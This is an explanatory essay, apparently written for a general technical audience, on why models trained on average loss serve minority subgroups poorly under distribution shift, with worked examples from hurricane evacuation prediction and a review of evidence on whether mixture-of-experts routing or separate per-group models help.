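# Why a single model fails minority subgroups when the population changes, and whether mixture-of-experts routing helps

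## Subgroups, distribution shift and mixture-of-experts models

A predictive model estimates an outcome from facts about a case, such as a patient's test results or a household's income and distance from the coast. Analysts fit the model to cases whose outcomes they know, then use it on cases whose outcomes they don't. The two sets often come from different populations, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. When a model loses accuracy under such a shift, accuracy can fall far more for some groups than for others, and a score averaged over everybody does not show which. One proposed remedy is the mixture-of-experts model, an old design now common in language models. It replaces the single model with several, plus a component that sets how much each one contributes to the prediction for a given case.

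Suppose emergency planners in Georgia want to predict which households will evacuate before a hurricane. They have few local records, so they use a model fitted to households in Florida. When they test it on a few hundred Georgia households, its predictions are right for 80% of them. The model could reach roughly that accuracy by being right about nine in ten households with a car and wrong about most of those without one, which are the households that need a bus. *PASM* (Qian and Dong, 2026), named after the model it proposes, studied this kind of transfer between populations using survey answers from 822 people in Texas, Florida and Georgia after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma.

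### Regimes and origins

A global model uses one set of parameters (the numbers adjusted during fitting) for everybody. It can take age, income and housing type as inputs and respond to all of them, so a mobile home on the coast and a brick house inland get different predictions. But it cannot give different predictions for two households whose recorded descriptions match.

A subgroup is any part of the population. Some subgroups have names, such as women over 65. Others are hidden, meaning that their members are in the data but no column marks them. A minority subgroup is one that is rare in the training data, though it may well be a majority somewhere else. Researchers sometimes also use the outcome to define subgroups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds,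 then defined subgroups by background and by bird type, which is the outcome the model predicts. The smallest subgroup, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

A "regime" is one stable rule that links a person's circumstances to the outcome. Suppose two coffee drinkers, one in Miami and one in Atlanta, both buy whichever brand is cheapest that week, and each has a neighbour who sticks to one brand whatever it costs. The two bargain hunters share a regime although they live in different cities, and their neighbours share another. The city is their origin, which is the place, dataset or institution a case comes from. Sorting these four customers by city would put both regimes in each group.

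Evacuation research has a similar pair of regimes. Qian and Dong cite wildfire studies that identify "evacuation-keen" and "evacuation-reluctant" households, and either kind can live in any state. A subgroup can also include both regimes, as women over 65 in Florida presumably do. The distinction between regime and origin matters a good deal for transfer to a new state such as Georgia. A model that separates keen from reluctant households can reuse what it learned about each kind there, whereas one that separates Floridians from Texans has no group for Georgians, only the local habits of two other states.

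### The average and the worst group

Training needs a loss, written ℓ, which is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Average-loss training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the parameters θ with the smallest mean loss over the n training cases:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the description of case i and $y_i$ is its outcome. Sagawa and colleagues describe minimising this sum as the standard training procedure. Every case has the same weight, 1/n, so a subgroup's total weight is proportional to its size. If subgroup g makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the training data and has a mean loss of $L_g$, training minimises $\sum_g \pi_g L_g$.

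Average accuracy has the same weighting built in. Take 1,000 test cases, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority subgroup, and a model that gets all of the 900 right and 50 of the 100. Its average accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 95\%$$

An accuracy of 50% on a yes-or-no question is what random guessing would achieve. It is also the lowest accuracy possible for a subgroup of this size when the overall average is 95%, since all 50 errors are already in the subgroup. Accuracy can be even lower in a smaller subgroup. A model could be wrong about every member of a subgroup that makes up 5% of the cases and still score 95% overall.

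Worst-group accuracy is the obvious correction. The analyst computes accuracy for each subgroup separately and keeps the lowest figure:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test cases in subgroup g, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the example it is 50%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, note that most work in the field treats this number as the gold standard, though they report others beside it, such as precision in the worst case and calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, goes a step further and trains the model to minimise the worst group's error in place of the average.

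The measure only covers subgroups that someone has listed. If the list divides people by age and sex, a model can do very badly on households without a car and the measure won't show it. The measure is also noisy for small groups. With 20 test cases in a subgroup, the standard error on an accuracy of 50% is about 11 percentage points.

### How a source and a target can differ

The source is the population that supplied the training data, and the target is the one on which people use the model. In 2009 Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, used the term dataset shift for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between the two. That joint distribution splits into two factors:

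$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

P(x) is how common each set of circumstances is, and P(y|x) is how often an outcome follows from given circumstances.

In a covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes. Suppose mobile homes are more common in Georgia than in the Florida sample, but people in mobile homes decide the same way in both states. The rule that the model was fitted to approximate in Florida then also holds in Georgia, but the model may still predict poorly there if the Florida sample had too few mobile homes to learn from.

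In a conditional shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same inputs lead to different outcomes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give the example of a model that predicts which households receive food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so two households in different states can have the same income and number of children but differ in whether they get food stamps. More data from the state the model was trained on would not fix its errors in another state. Reddy and colleagues call this concept shift, while Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, call it Y|X-shift and use X-shift for a change in the inputs.

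A mix shift leaves every regime as it was and changes only their shares of the population. If regime r has share $\alpha_r$ in the source and $\beta_r$ in the target, then

$$P_{\text{source}} = \sum_r \alpha_r P_r, \qquad P_{\text{target}} = \sum_r \beta_r P_r$$

with the same $P_r$ on both sides. Yang and colleagues write the equations for subgroups and call the change a subpopulation shift. Two hospitals can serve as the example, as they do for Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*: the same kinds of patients come to both, in different proportions.

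A mix shift can change a model's average score substantially even when its accuracy on each group stays the same. The model that scored 100% on the majority and 50% on the minority averaged 95% when the minority made up 10% of the cases. If the minority grows to 40%, the average falls to 80%. In the extreme case, a regime is absent from the source but present in the target, so the training data contain no examples of it.

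### When nobody records the regime

These categories are cleaner on paper than in data. To anyone who cannot see the regimes, a mix shift looks like a conditional shift.

In a hypothetical example, keen households in every state leave 80% of the time after a mandatory evacuation order, and reluctant ones leave 20% of the time. Keen households make up three quarters of those under such an order in the source but one quarter in the target.

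$$\text{source: } 0.75 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 65\%$$

$$\text{target: } 0.25 \times 80\% + 0.75 \times 20\% = 35\%$$

An analyst who knows about the order and the decision, but not the regime, finds that the same circumstances lead to departure 65% of the time in one state and 35% in the other. By definition that is a conditional shift. Yet no household follows a different rule from its counterpart across the border. In general,

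$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

and the left-hand side can move when P(r|x) moves, even if each regime's own rule P(y|x, r) stays fixed. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call the unobserved version a latent subgroup shift. They show that an analyst who takes it for a covariate shift, and so reuses the source's P(y|x), has an error that no amount of source data removes.

Reddy and colleagues extend this argument from regimes to any hidden variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome. When the distribution of that variable changes, covariate shift and conditional shift can appear together. Liu and colleagues give a medical example, in which diet, exercise and smoking affect who falls ill but are missing from the records.

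Whether a shift counts as conditional depends partly on which variables were recorded. If the survey had included a question whose answer revealed the regime perfectly, the same change between states would have been an ordinary covariate shift. The remedy depends on what caused the shift. If the mix of regimes changed, the source data may already contain examples of every regime the target needs, and the modeller has to tell them apart. If the eligibility rules changed, the source data may contain nothing useful about the target's rule. In that worst case, Liu and colleagues warn, the modeller may have to overhaul the data collection.

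### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model consists of several sub-models, the experts, and a router (also called a gate), which assigns weights to the experts from the input. Its output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{prediction}(x) = \sum_{k} g_k(x)\, f_k(x)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the prediction of expert k and $g_k(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Usually the router computes a score for each expert and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Qian and Dong first divide the scores by a number called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the weight is concentrated on the expert with the highest score.

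Suppose that one expert has learned the keen regime and gives a household an 80% chance of leaving, while another has learned the reluctant regime and gives it 20%. The router's scores for these experts are 2 and 0. Soft routing blends the experts' outputs. At a temperature of one, softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the prediction is about 73%. Hard routing uses only the top-scoring expert and returns 80%. Top-k routing is a compromise that blends the outputs of the k highest-scoring experts and gives the rest a weight of zero. When the scores are close, soft routing avoids relying on one expert. Hard routing avoids running the other experts, but if the router picks the wrong one, the prediction is off by the full difference between the two experts' predictions.

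The routing weights depend only on x, so a mixture-of-experts model, like a global model, gives identical predictions for two households with identical recorded descriptions. If the description contains no information about the regime, the router can at most reflect how common each regime was in the source. If something in x does indicate which rule applies, the model can represent conflicting rules without forcing one set of parameters to compromise between them.

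Training normally fits the router and the experts together. A common failure is router collapse, in which the router sends nearly all cases to the same few experts. The usual remedy is load balancing, a training penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally.

The design dates from 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* to train many separate networks, each on a subset of the cases. They wanted to avoid interference, which makes a single network learn slowly and generalise poorly when it has to perform different subtasks. They tested the design on four vowels spoken by 75 men, women and children, and different experts came to specialise in different pairs of similar vowels. The mixtures reached the same 90% test accuracy as ordinary networks in about half as many passes through the data.

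In these early versions the mixture was the whole model. In 2013 Eigen and colleagues made mixtures into parts of a deeper network, and Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, then introduced a sparse layer of up to thousands of experts, of which only a handful run for any input. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization using Large Pretrained Models with Mixture-of-Adapters*, trace this work through the language models GShard and GLaM and the image model V-MoE, and Qian and Dong add Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. Sparse models are attractive because they can hold far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. They are not meant to improve fairness between groups of people. In the language models of Shazeer and colleagues, the router picks experts afresh at each position in a text, so it sorts fragments of language rather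 than people.

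## Why training on the average favours the majority

Training on the average loss weights each subgroup by its share of the data. The effect on a minority is easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

### One slope for two regimes

Suppose planners score the strength of hurricane warnings in each household's area, x, and the household's inclination to leave, y, both relative to their averages. Nine in ten households belong to regime A and are more inclined to leave when warnings are stronger, so y = x. The rest belong to regime B and distrust warnings so much that stronger ones make them less inclined to leave, so y = −x. In both regimes, x has mean 0 and variance 1. The global model is a straight line that predicts y as wx, and training chooses only the slope w.

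The mean squared error is (1 − w)² in regime A and (1 + w)² in regime B, so training minimises

$$0.9\,(1-w)^2 + 0.1\,(1+w)^2$$

The minimum is at w = 0.8. At that slope the error is 0.04 for A, 3.24 for B and 0.36 on average.

A model that ignored the warnings and always predicted 0 would have an error of 1 in both regimes. Compared with that model, the fitted line reduces the average error by 64%, but its error in regime B is more than three times as large. Adding more households in the same proportions would not help, because the slope would still be 0.8.

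If the two regimes become equally common, the model's average error becomes (0.04 + 3.24)/2 = 1.64, purely because the mix changed. If the planners retrain a single slope on the new mix, they get w = 0 and an error of 1 in both regimes. This makes the errors equal, but the model is now useless for both groups because its predictions ignore the input.

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with yes-or-no outcomes. A positive input means "yes" in the majority and "no" in the minority. The most accurate linear classifier gets the whole majority right and the whole minority wrong. Even with group membership as an input, no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy in both groups at once.

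### Three causes of the same failure

An error of 3.24 for regime B could come about in three ways, and people often run them together. They need different remedies.

In this example, the inputs don't reveal the regime. Among households with any given x, nine tenths have the outcome x and one tenth have −x, so the mean outcome is 0.9x − 0.1x = 0.8x. No model of any size can achieve a lower average squared error than predicting 0.8x. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for two groups whose inputs have the same distribution. For any model without access to group membership, the error in the group it serves worse is at least half the average disagreement between the two groups' rules. The remedy is to collect another input, such as answers to a survey question about trust in officials.

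Partial information causes a milder form of this problem, even when the same rule holds for every group. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyses a regression on a noisily measured input. The noise makes the fitted line flatter than the true one, and predictions are least accurate for groups far from the population mean. A majority pulls that mean towards itself, so its predictions tend to be more accurate.

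Suppose instead that the survey records the regime, as r = 1 for A and r = −1 for B. The outcome is now exactly r times x. Yet a linear regression on x and r still gives x a slope of 0.8, and gives r a coefficient of zero. Including r only lets the model shift the line up or down, but regime B needs a line with the opposite slope. Here the model is too simple, and adding the product rx as a third input brings everyone's error to zero.

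*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) reports a similar effect in clinical models. Adding age group and sex to a logistic regression that screens for sleep apnoea lowered overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Test data showed the same kind of harm. The extra inputs adjusted each group's predictions up or down, but every other factor kept the same weight for everyone.

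Finally, even if the inputs reveal the regime and the model can express both rules, the minority may supply too few examples for the model to learn its rule. Ten households are plenty for estimating one slope but far too few for estimating thirty. The remedy is to collect more minority cases or find a way to use the majority's cases as well.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into terms that roughly match these causes:

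$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

Noise is the error that the best possible predictor would still make given the recorded variables. Some of it comes from variables that were not recorded, and some is randomness that no extra survey question would remove. Bias is error from a model class that cannot fit the group, and variance is error that depends on which cases happened to be in the training set.

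Given this split, a practical check is to train on larger and larger samples and measure each group's error. More data reduces variance but leaves the other two terms mostly unchanged. When Chen and colleagues predicted who earns over $50,000, the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Their fitted curves implied that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Closing it would require changing the variables or the model.

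A small group does not always have a higher error rate than a large one, because some groups are easier to predict. In the same authors' model of deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 70.8%.

A mixture of experts supplies only one of these remedies, the richer model. It adds neither new variables nor minority cases.

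### Shortcuts

In the two-regime example, people follow opposite rules, but a minority can fare badly even when one rule would fit everybody. In the bird photographs of Sagawa and colleagues, whether the correct label is "waterbird" depends on the bird, not the background. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome for most training cases but doesn't determine it. It is misleading in the rare pictures, such as those of waterbirds on land.

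In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on the average loss until it fitted nearly every training picture, including those in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. On new pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group, so it had memorised the few waterbirds on land without learning much from them about others. When the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, where blond men were rare, accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

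They then added a strong penalty on large parameter values, so that the network could no longer memorise everything. Average test accuracy hardly changed, at 95.7%, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 35.7% on the training pictures and 21.3% on new ones. With limited capacity, the network had to get some pictures wrong, and errors on the smallest group raised the average loss least. It still had enough capacity to learn a better rule, since the same architecture under the same penalty reached 84.6% in the worst group when they trained it with group DRO.

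The order in which a network learns features explains much of this. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. If the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures and is easier to detect, a rule based on background lowers the loss on nearly all of them early in training. Those pictures then contribute little to the gradient, so they do little to make the network learn the bird's shape. The exceptions still have a high loss, but they are few, and a large network can memorise them one by one.

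Recent theory supports this account in simplified settings. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows, both in theory and in experiments, that networks learn the misleading feature faster early in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network whose true signal depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. This signal is the same kind of product as r times x. When the data also contain a simpler linear shortcut, the shortcut competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. A network may therefore be slow to use the regime even when it is recorded.

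A network can learn to rely on a shortcut even when no majority group favours it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined pairs of pictures, always putting a handwritten 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label perfectly, but every network they trained, including larger ones, relied entirely on the digit. The 2026 paper reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicle, which suggests that networks can learn to use it but ordinary training doesn't lead them to.

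More data can change which feature a model relies on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and its exceptions. A shortcut is a short rule with exceptions. If 5% of cases are exceptions, there are 50 of them in a thousand cases and 50,000 in a million, while the length of the more complex rule hardly changes. At some sample size, the complex rule therefore gives the shorter total description. The paper's experiments on partly synthetic data followed the predicted sequence. The theory also implies that more data can lead a network to complex features that are themselves unreliable.

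Even among models pretrained on far more varied data, size alone doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, without training them further. It compared ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a general recognition test, with worst-group accuracy on the celebrity portraits and on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model about the type of car. The table gives rank correlations between model size and accuracy, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means no relation.

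| | ImageNet, average accuracy | Portraits, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Three models with ImageNet scores within about two points of each other scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% in the worst UrbanCars group. Curation of the training data made a large difference, with models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaging 78.7% in that group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 4.2 points lower on average in the worst UrbanCars group, but the individual results split almost evenly between gains and losses. I read this as showing no reliable benefit from size, and little evidence of harm.

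These models are small by current standards. Models that answer questions about images in conversation are closer to what people use. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns from real images, and even the best often relied on the patterns. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result may not reflect how common the failure is now.

### One model or one per group

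If a shared model performs poorly on the minority, an alternative is to train a separate model for each group. Researchers call these decoupled or split classifiers. Whether they help depends on how much the groups' rules differ and how many cases the smaller group has.

In the two-regime example, whether a separate model for regime B is more accurate than the shared one depends on how many households it is fitted to and how much the regimes' slopes differ. Suppose the outcomes have random noise with variance 1 and the planners know each household's regime. A slope fitted only to n households from regime B then has an extra error of about 1/n. With ten households that is about 0.1, compared with 3.24 for the shared slope, so the separate model is much more accurate. If regime B's true slope were 0.9 instead of −1, the shared slope would be about 0.99 and its extra error on regime B would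 be only 0.0081. The separate model would then need about 110 households from regime B to match the shared model's accuracy, once the shared slope's sampling error is included.

Dwork and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for classifiers. Their method trains one model per group but can include the other groups' cases at a reduced weight. By their error bound, a group with $n_k$ cases should ignore everybody else's data when

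$$n_k \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}$$

Here |C| is the number of candidate classifiers, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Δ is the most that one classifier's advantage over another can differ between two groups. With 1,000 candidates and a δ of 5%, the threshold is about 2,100 cases if Δ is 0.1 and 85 if it is 0.5. Below the threshold, the best weight for outsiders' data is strictly between zero and one. The bound describes the worst case, so its scaling is more useful than the exact numbers.

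They tried the method with linear regression on about 45 public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no column to define the groups. The method reduced the loss on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. Without the borrowed data, however, separate models did significantly worse than a shared one on a number of datasets. Chen and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that separate classifiers raised the error for both groups.

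Wang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, splitting (training a separate model for each group) never hurts. It helps most when two groups have similar inputs but different rules linking inputs to outputs. It doesn't help if the rules are the same. It also doesn't help if the groups' inputs don't overlap at all, because a flexible enough shared model can then apply each group's rule to that group's inputs. They checked this on 40 datasets with at least 8,000 cases per group. Two datasets clearly combined similar inputs with different rules, and splitting helped a lot on both.

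Separate models get part of their advantage from being told which group each case belongs to. A router that replaces group labels has to infer the group from the inputs, and splitting helps most when the inputs look alike, which is when they reveal least about the group. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, in a simplified model of the bird pictures, separate classifiers beat the best single one by 14.6 percentage points in the worse group. The minority's classifier can use the background in reverse, but this also requires knowing that the background is misleading in a given picture. Garg and colleagues accept that the gain in practice depends on sorting cases correctly.

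Training separate models for patient groups gives mixed results, even when the groups are known. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared a generic model with separate logistic regressions on six clinical datasets. On the largest, with 25,366 patients, separate models cut the overall error by 3.2 points and one group's error by 20.8 points. On another dataset, separate models slightly reduced the average error but increased it by 10% for HIV-positive patients over 30. No technique avoided harm on every dataset, so Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend checking each group and giving it whichever model predicts best.

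*Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) simulates groups of 300 and 100 people with 30 input variables, a few of which have different effects in the two groups. Separate models did well for the large group and poorly for the small one. A shared model with only a group indicator also did poorly for the small group because it could not adjust the variables' effects by group. The best results came from an intermediate design, a shared model that could adjust each effect by group, with a penalty that discouraged needless adjustments.

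### The case for a flexible global model

That last design is still one model, and so is the regression that solves the two-regime example with the product rx. Blaming global models as such is open to a serious objection, because a mixture of experts is also a single function from inputs to predictions, and a sufficiently flexible network without experts can approximate it.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which one group has inputs centred on −μ and positive outcomes above that point, while the other has inputs centred on μ and positive outcomes below it. If models can use only a single cut-off, any shared model is wrong about at least half of one group. If they can use intervals, the rule "positive between −μ and μ" is almost perfect for both groups when they are far apart. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with enough units. In their tests, splitting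 logistic regressions by group helped on some datasets where splitting decision trees, which are more flexible, helped little.

Forecasters have also debated whether to fit one model to each time series (a "local" model) or one to all of them (a "global" model). *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) proves that the two approaches can produce the same forecasts, even when the series are not alike. In the simulations of *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), local models were competitive when the series were long and different from one another. Complex global models did well when the series were different but short. A minority with little data is in this second situation.

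Unlike the planners' line, a forecasting model takes the earlier behaviour of the same series as input. One past warning and the household's response would reveal the sign of that household's slope. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained a single transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences that each followed one of several linear rules. It came close to the best possible predictor, which weights each rule by how well it has fitted the sequence so far. *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) proves that a transformer can carry out such a procedure for two exactly opposite slopes. One set of parameters can therefore serve both regimes if the input contains some history.

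A single model can represent a function that serves both regimes, but training may not find it. The bird classifier of Sagawa and colleagues could represent a rule that worked on every background, yet training on average loss led it to a different one. Separate experts might make the right division between regimes easier to find, or let the model find it from fewer cases. Testing this requires comparing a mixture with a single network of similar size trained on the same inputs, since beating a linear model would only show that the linear model was too simple.

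## Evidence that the same circumstances lead to different behaviour in different populations

A mixture of experts is most useful when people follow different rules. The case for using one therefore depends partly on how often models fail in a new place because the rule has changed (a conditional shift) rather than because the inputs have.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts who has a job. Trained on people in West Virginia, it is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may drop because Maryland has more people whose employment is hard to predict, or because people with the same description have different chances of being employed in the two states.

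To separate these explanations, Cai and colleagues compare the states on descriptions that are common in both. A description that never occurs in West Virginia is no help in judging whether the rule changed, because there are no West Virginian outcomes to compare. If p(x) and q(x) are how common the description x is in the source and the target, they define a shared population S with

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

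which is large only where both p(x) and q(x) are. In practice they train a classifier to guess which state each person comes from and give the most weight to people whose state is hard to guess.

Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's mean loss on source cases with description x, and $R_Q(x)$ its mean loss on target cases with the same description. The rise in loss from source to target is then

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{rule}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

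where the subscript on E is the population over which the loss is averaged. The middle term holds the inputs fixed and switches from the source's outcomes to the target's, so it is the part due to conditional shift. The outer terms do the reverse, and their sum is the part due to a change in inputs.

Suppose an evacuation model is wrong about 10% of brick houses and 30% of mobile homes in Florida, but 20% and 50% in Georgia. Brick houses make up 80% of the Florida sample and 20% of the Georgia sample, so the overall error rises from 14% in Florida to 44% in Georgia. The shared population is half brick houses and half mobile homes. The model's error on it is 20% with Florida's error rates and 35% with Georgia's, so conditional shift accounts for 15 of the 30 points. The difference in housing accounts for the other 15, which are split between the two outer terms (6 between the Florida sample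 and the shared population, and 9 between the shared population and the Georgia sample).

The split helps the modeller choose a remedy. If the model fails because the inputs changed, the modeller can reweight the source data or collect cases of the kinds that are rare or missing in it. If it fails because the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed, Cai and colleagues suggest collecting outcomes in the target population or adding variables. In the West Virginia example, Namkoong traces the conditional shift to a missing variable, education, which affects employment (*Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*).

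The middle term measures a change in the model's loss, though, so it would rise even if the rule stayed the same but outcomes in the target were more random. It also can't distinguish a new regime from a new mix of old ones.

### How often the rule is to blame

Liu and colleagues applied this method in WhyShift, a collection of five large tables of real records. Three come from a US Census survey and are for predicting who earns over $50,000, who recently moved house and who has public health insurance. The other two are for predicting how severe a traffic accident is and whether a taxi ride lasts more than 30 minutes. They trained more than 86,000 model configurations, using 22 algorithms with 200 settings each for every source and target. To split the drop in accuracy, they used the best configuration of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

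The table shows seven pairs they picked to cover a range of shifts. The last column is the R² of a straight line relating source accuracy to target accuracy across all the models. An R² of 1 would mean source accuracy predicts target accuracy perfectly.

| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
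| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair by oversampling young people in the source and older people in the target, because so few of the natural shifts were driven by inputs.

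Across 169 pairs, the paper reports that conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of cases, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. Elsewhere, it gives the proportion of pairs with mainly conditional shift as 80%. There is also some doubt about which pairs these are, because the paper describes the 169 both as pairs that lost more than eight points and as all the possible pairs in its chosen settings. At least one of those settings (New York over time) lost only 6.4 points.

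None of this changes the basic finding much, but the finding does not give a general rate for all transfers. Nearly all the pairs compare places, and the tables have few inputs, nine for income and seven for taxi rides. With so little recorded about each case, differences in the missing variables will often show up as conditional shifts.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, a larger follow-up by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, supports this finding. It analysed 7,650 pairs from the three census tasks and found that conditional shifts were more prevalent in tables, whereas changes in the inputs dominate in images. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a picture usually contains whatever a person needs to name the object in it, so the correct label rarely depends on anything outside the picture. Success on image benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method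 will predict people's decisions well.

When changes in the inputs caused most of the drop, models that did well in the source also tended to do well in the target. The R² column shows that this relation was much weaker in the pairs with mostly conditional shift. An analyst who picks the most accurate model in Florida might therefore end up with a mediocre one for Georgia, and would need outcomes from Georgia to discover the mistake.

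### Where in the population the rule differs

Liu and colleagues also looked for the people whose outcomes had changed most. They again train a classifier to predict whether a case comes from the source or the target, and use it to weight both datasets towards the shared population. They then fit one model to the weighted source data and another to the weighted target data. Where the two models' predictions for the same circumstances differ strongly, the relationship between circumstances and outcomes has probably changed. They fit a small decision tree to the size of this difference, which describes the affected region as a short list of readable conditions.

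For income in California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified a region of women aged 31 or over with a college education, working roughly 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. With neural networks in place of XGBoost, the region was similar, covering women aged 39 or over with a college education who worked more than 35 hours. A ten-point drop in average accuracy can thus include a much larger change for one part of the population, and the method found that part without anyone specifying it beforehand. However, the method needs outcomes from the target population, so it can't detect the problem before the model has been in use there.

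Liu and colleagues found that adding 250 Puerto Ricans from the affected region to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random. They also added each person's English proficiency from the census survey, because many of the affected jobs depend on communication and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish. This reduced XGBoost's accuracy drop from 10.3 points to 2.1 and improved target accuracy for all 22 algorithms. Much of what had looked like a different rule in Puerto Rico was therefore a difference in English proficiency, which the original inputs had left out.

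English proficiency made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota. It helped in Puerto Rico because it was related to what had changed there, so it is not a general fix for conditional shift.

Do the rules also differ between demographic groups within one population? Liu and colleagues checked this on five datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. They trained a model on the largest group by race and sex, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. Their measure was relative regret:

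$$\text{relative regret} = \frac{\text{error of the source-trained model on the target}}{\text{error of the best model for the target}} - 1$$

A regret of 100% means twice as many errors as necessary. Regret measures transfer better than a drop in accuracy does, because accuracy can also drop when the second group is harder for any model to predict. Regret was small in all five datasets, so the rule learned from the largest group mostly worked for the smallest. This is one of the few direct tests of subgroups in this literature, and it doesn't support the idea that race and sex groups generally need their own models. Hidden groups, or groups like the Puerto Rican professionals, could still follow different rules.

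### Methods designed for transfer

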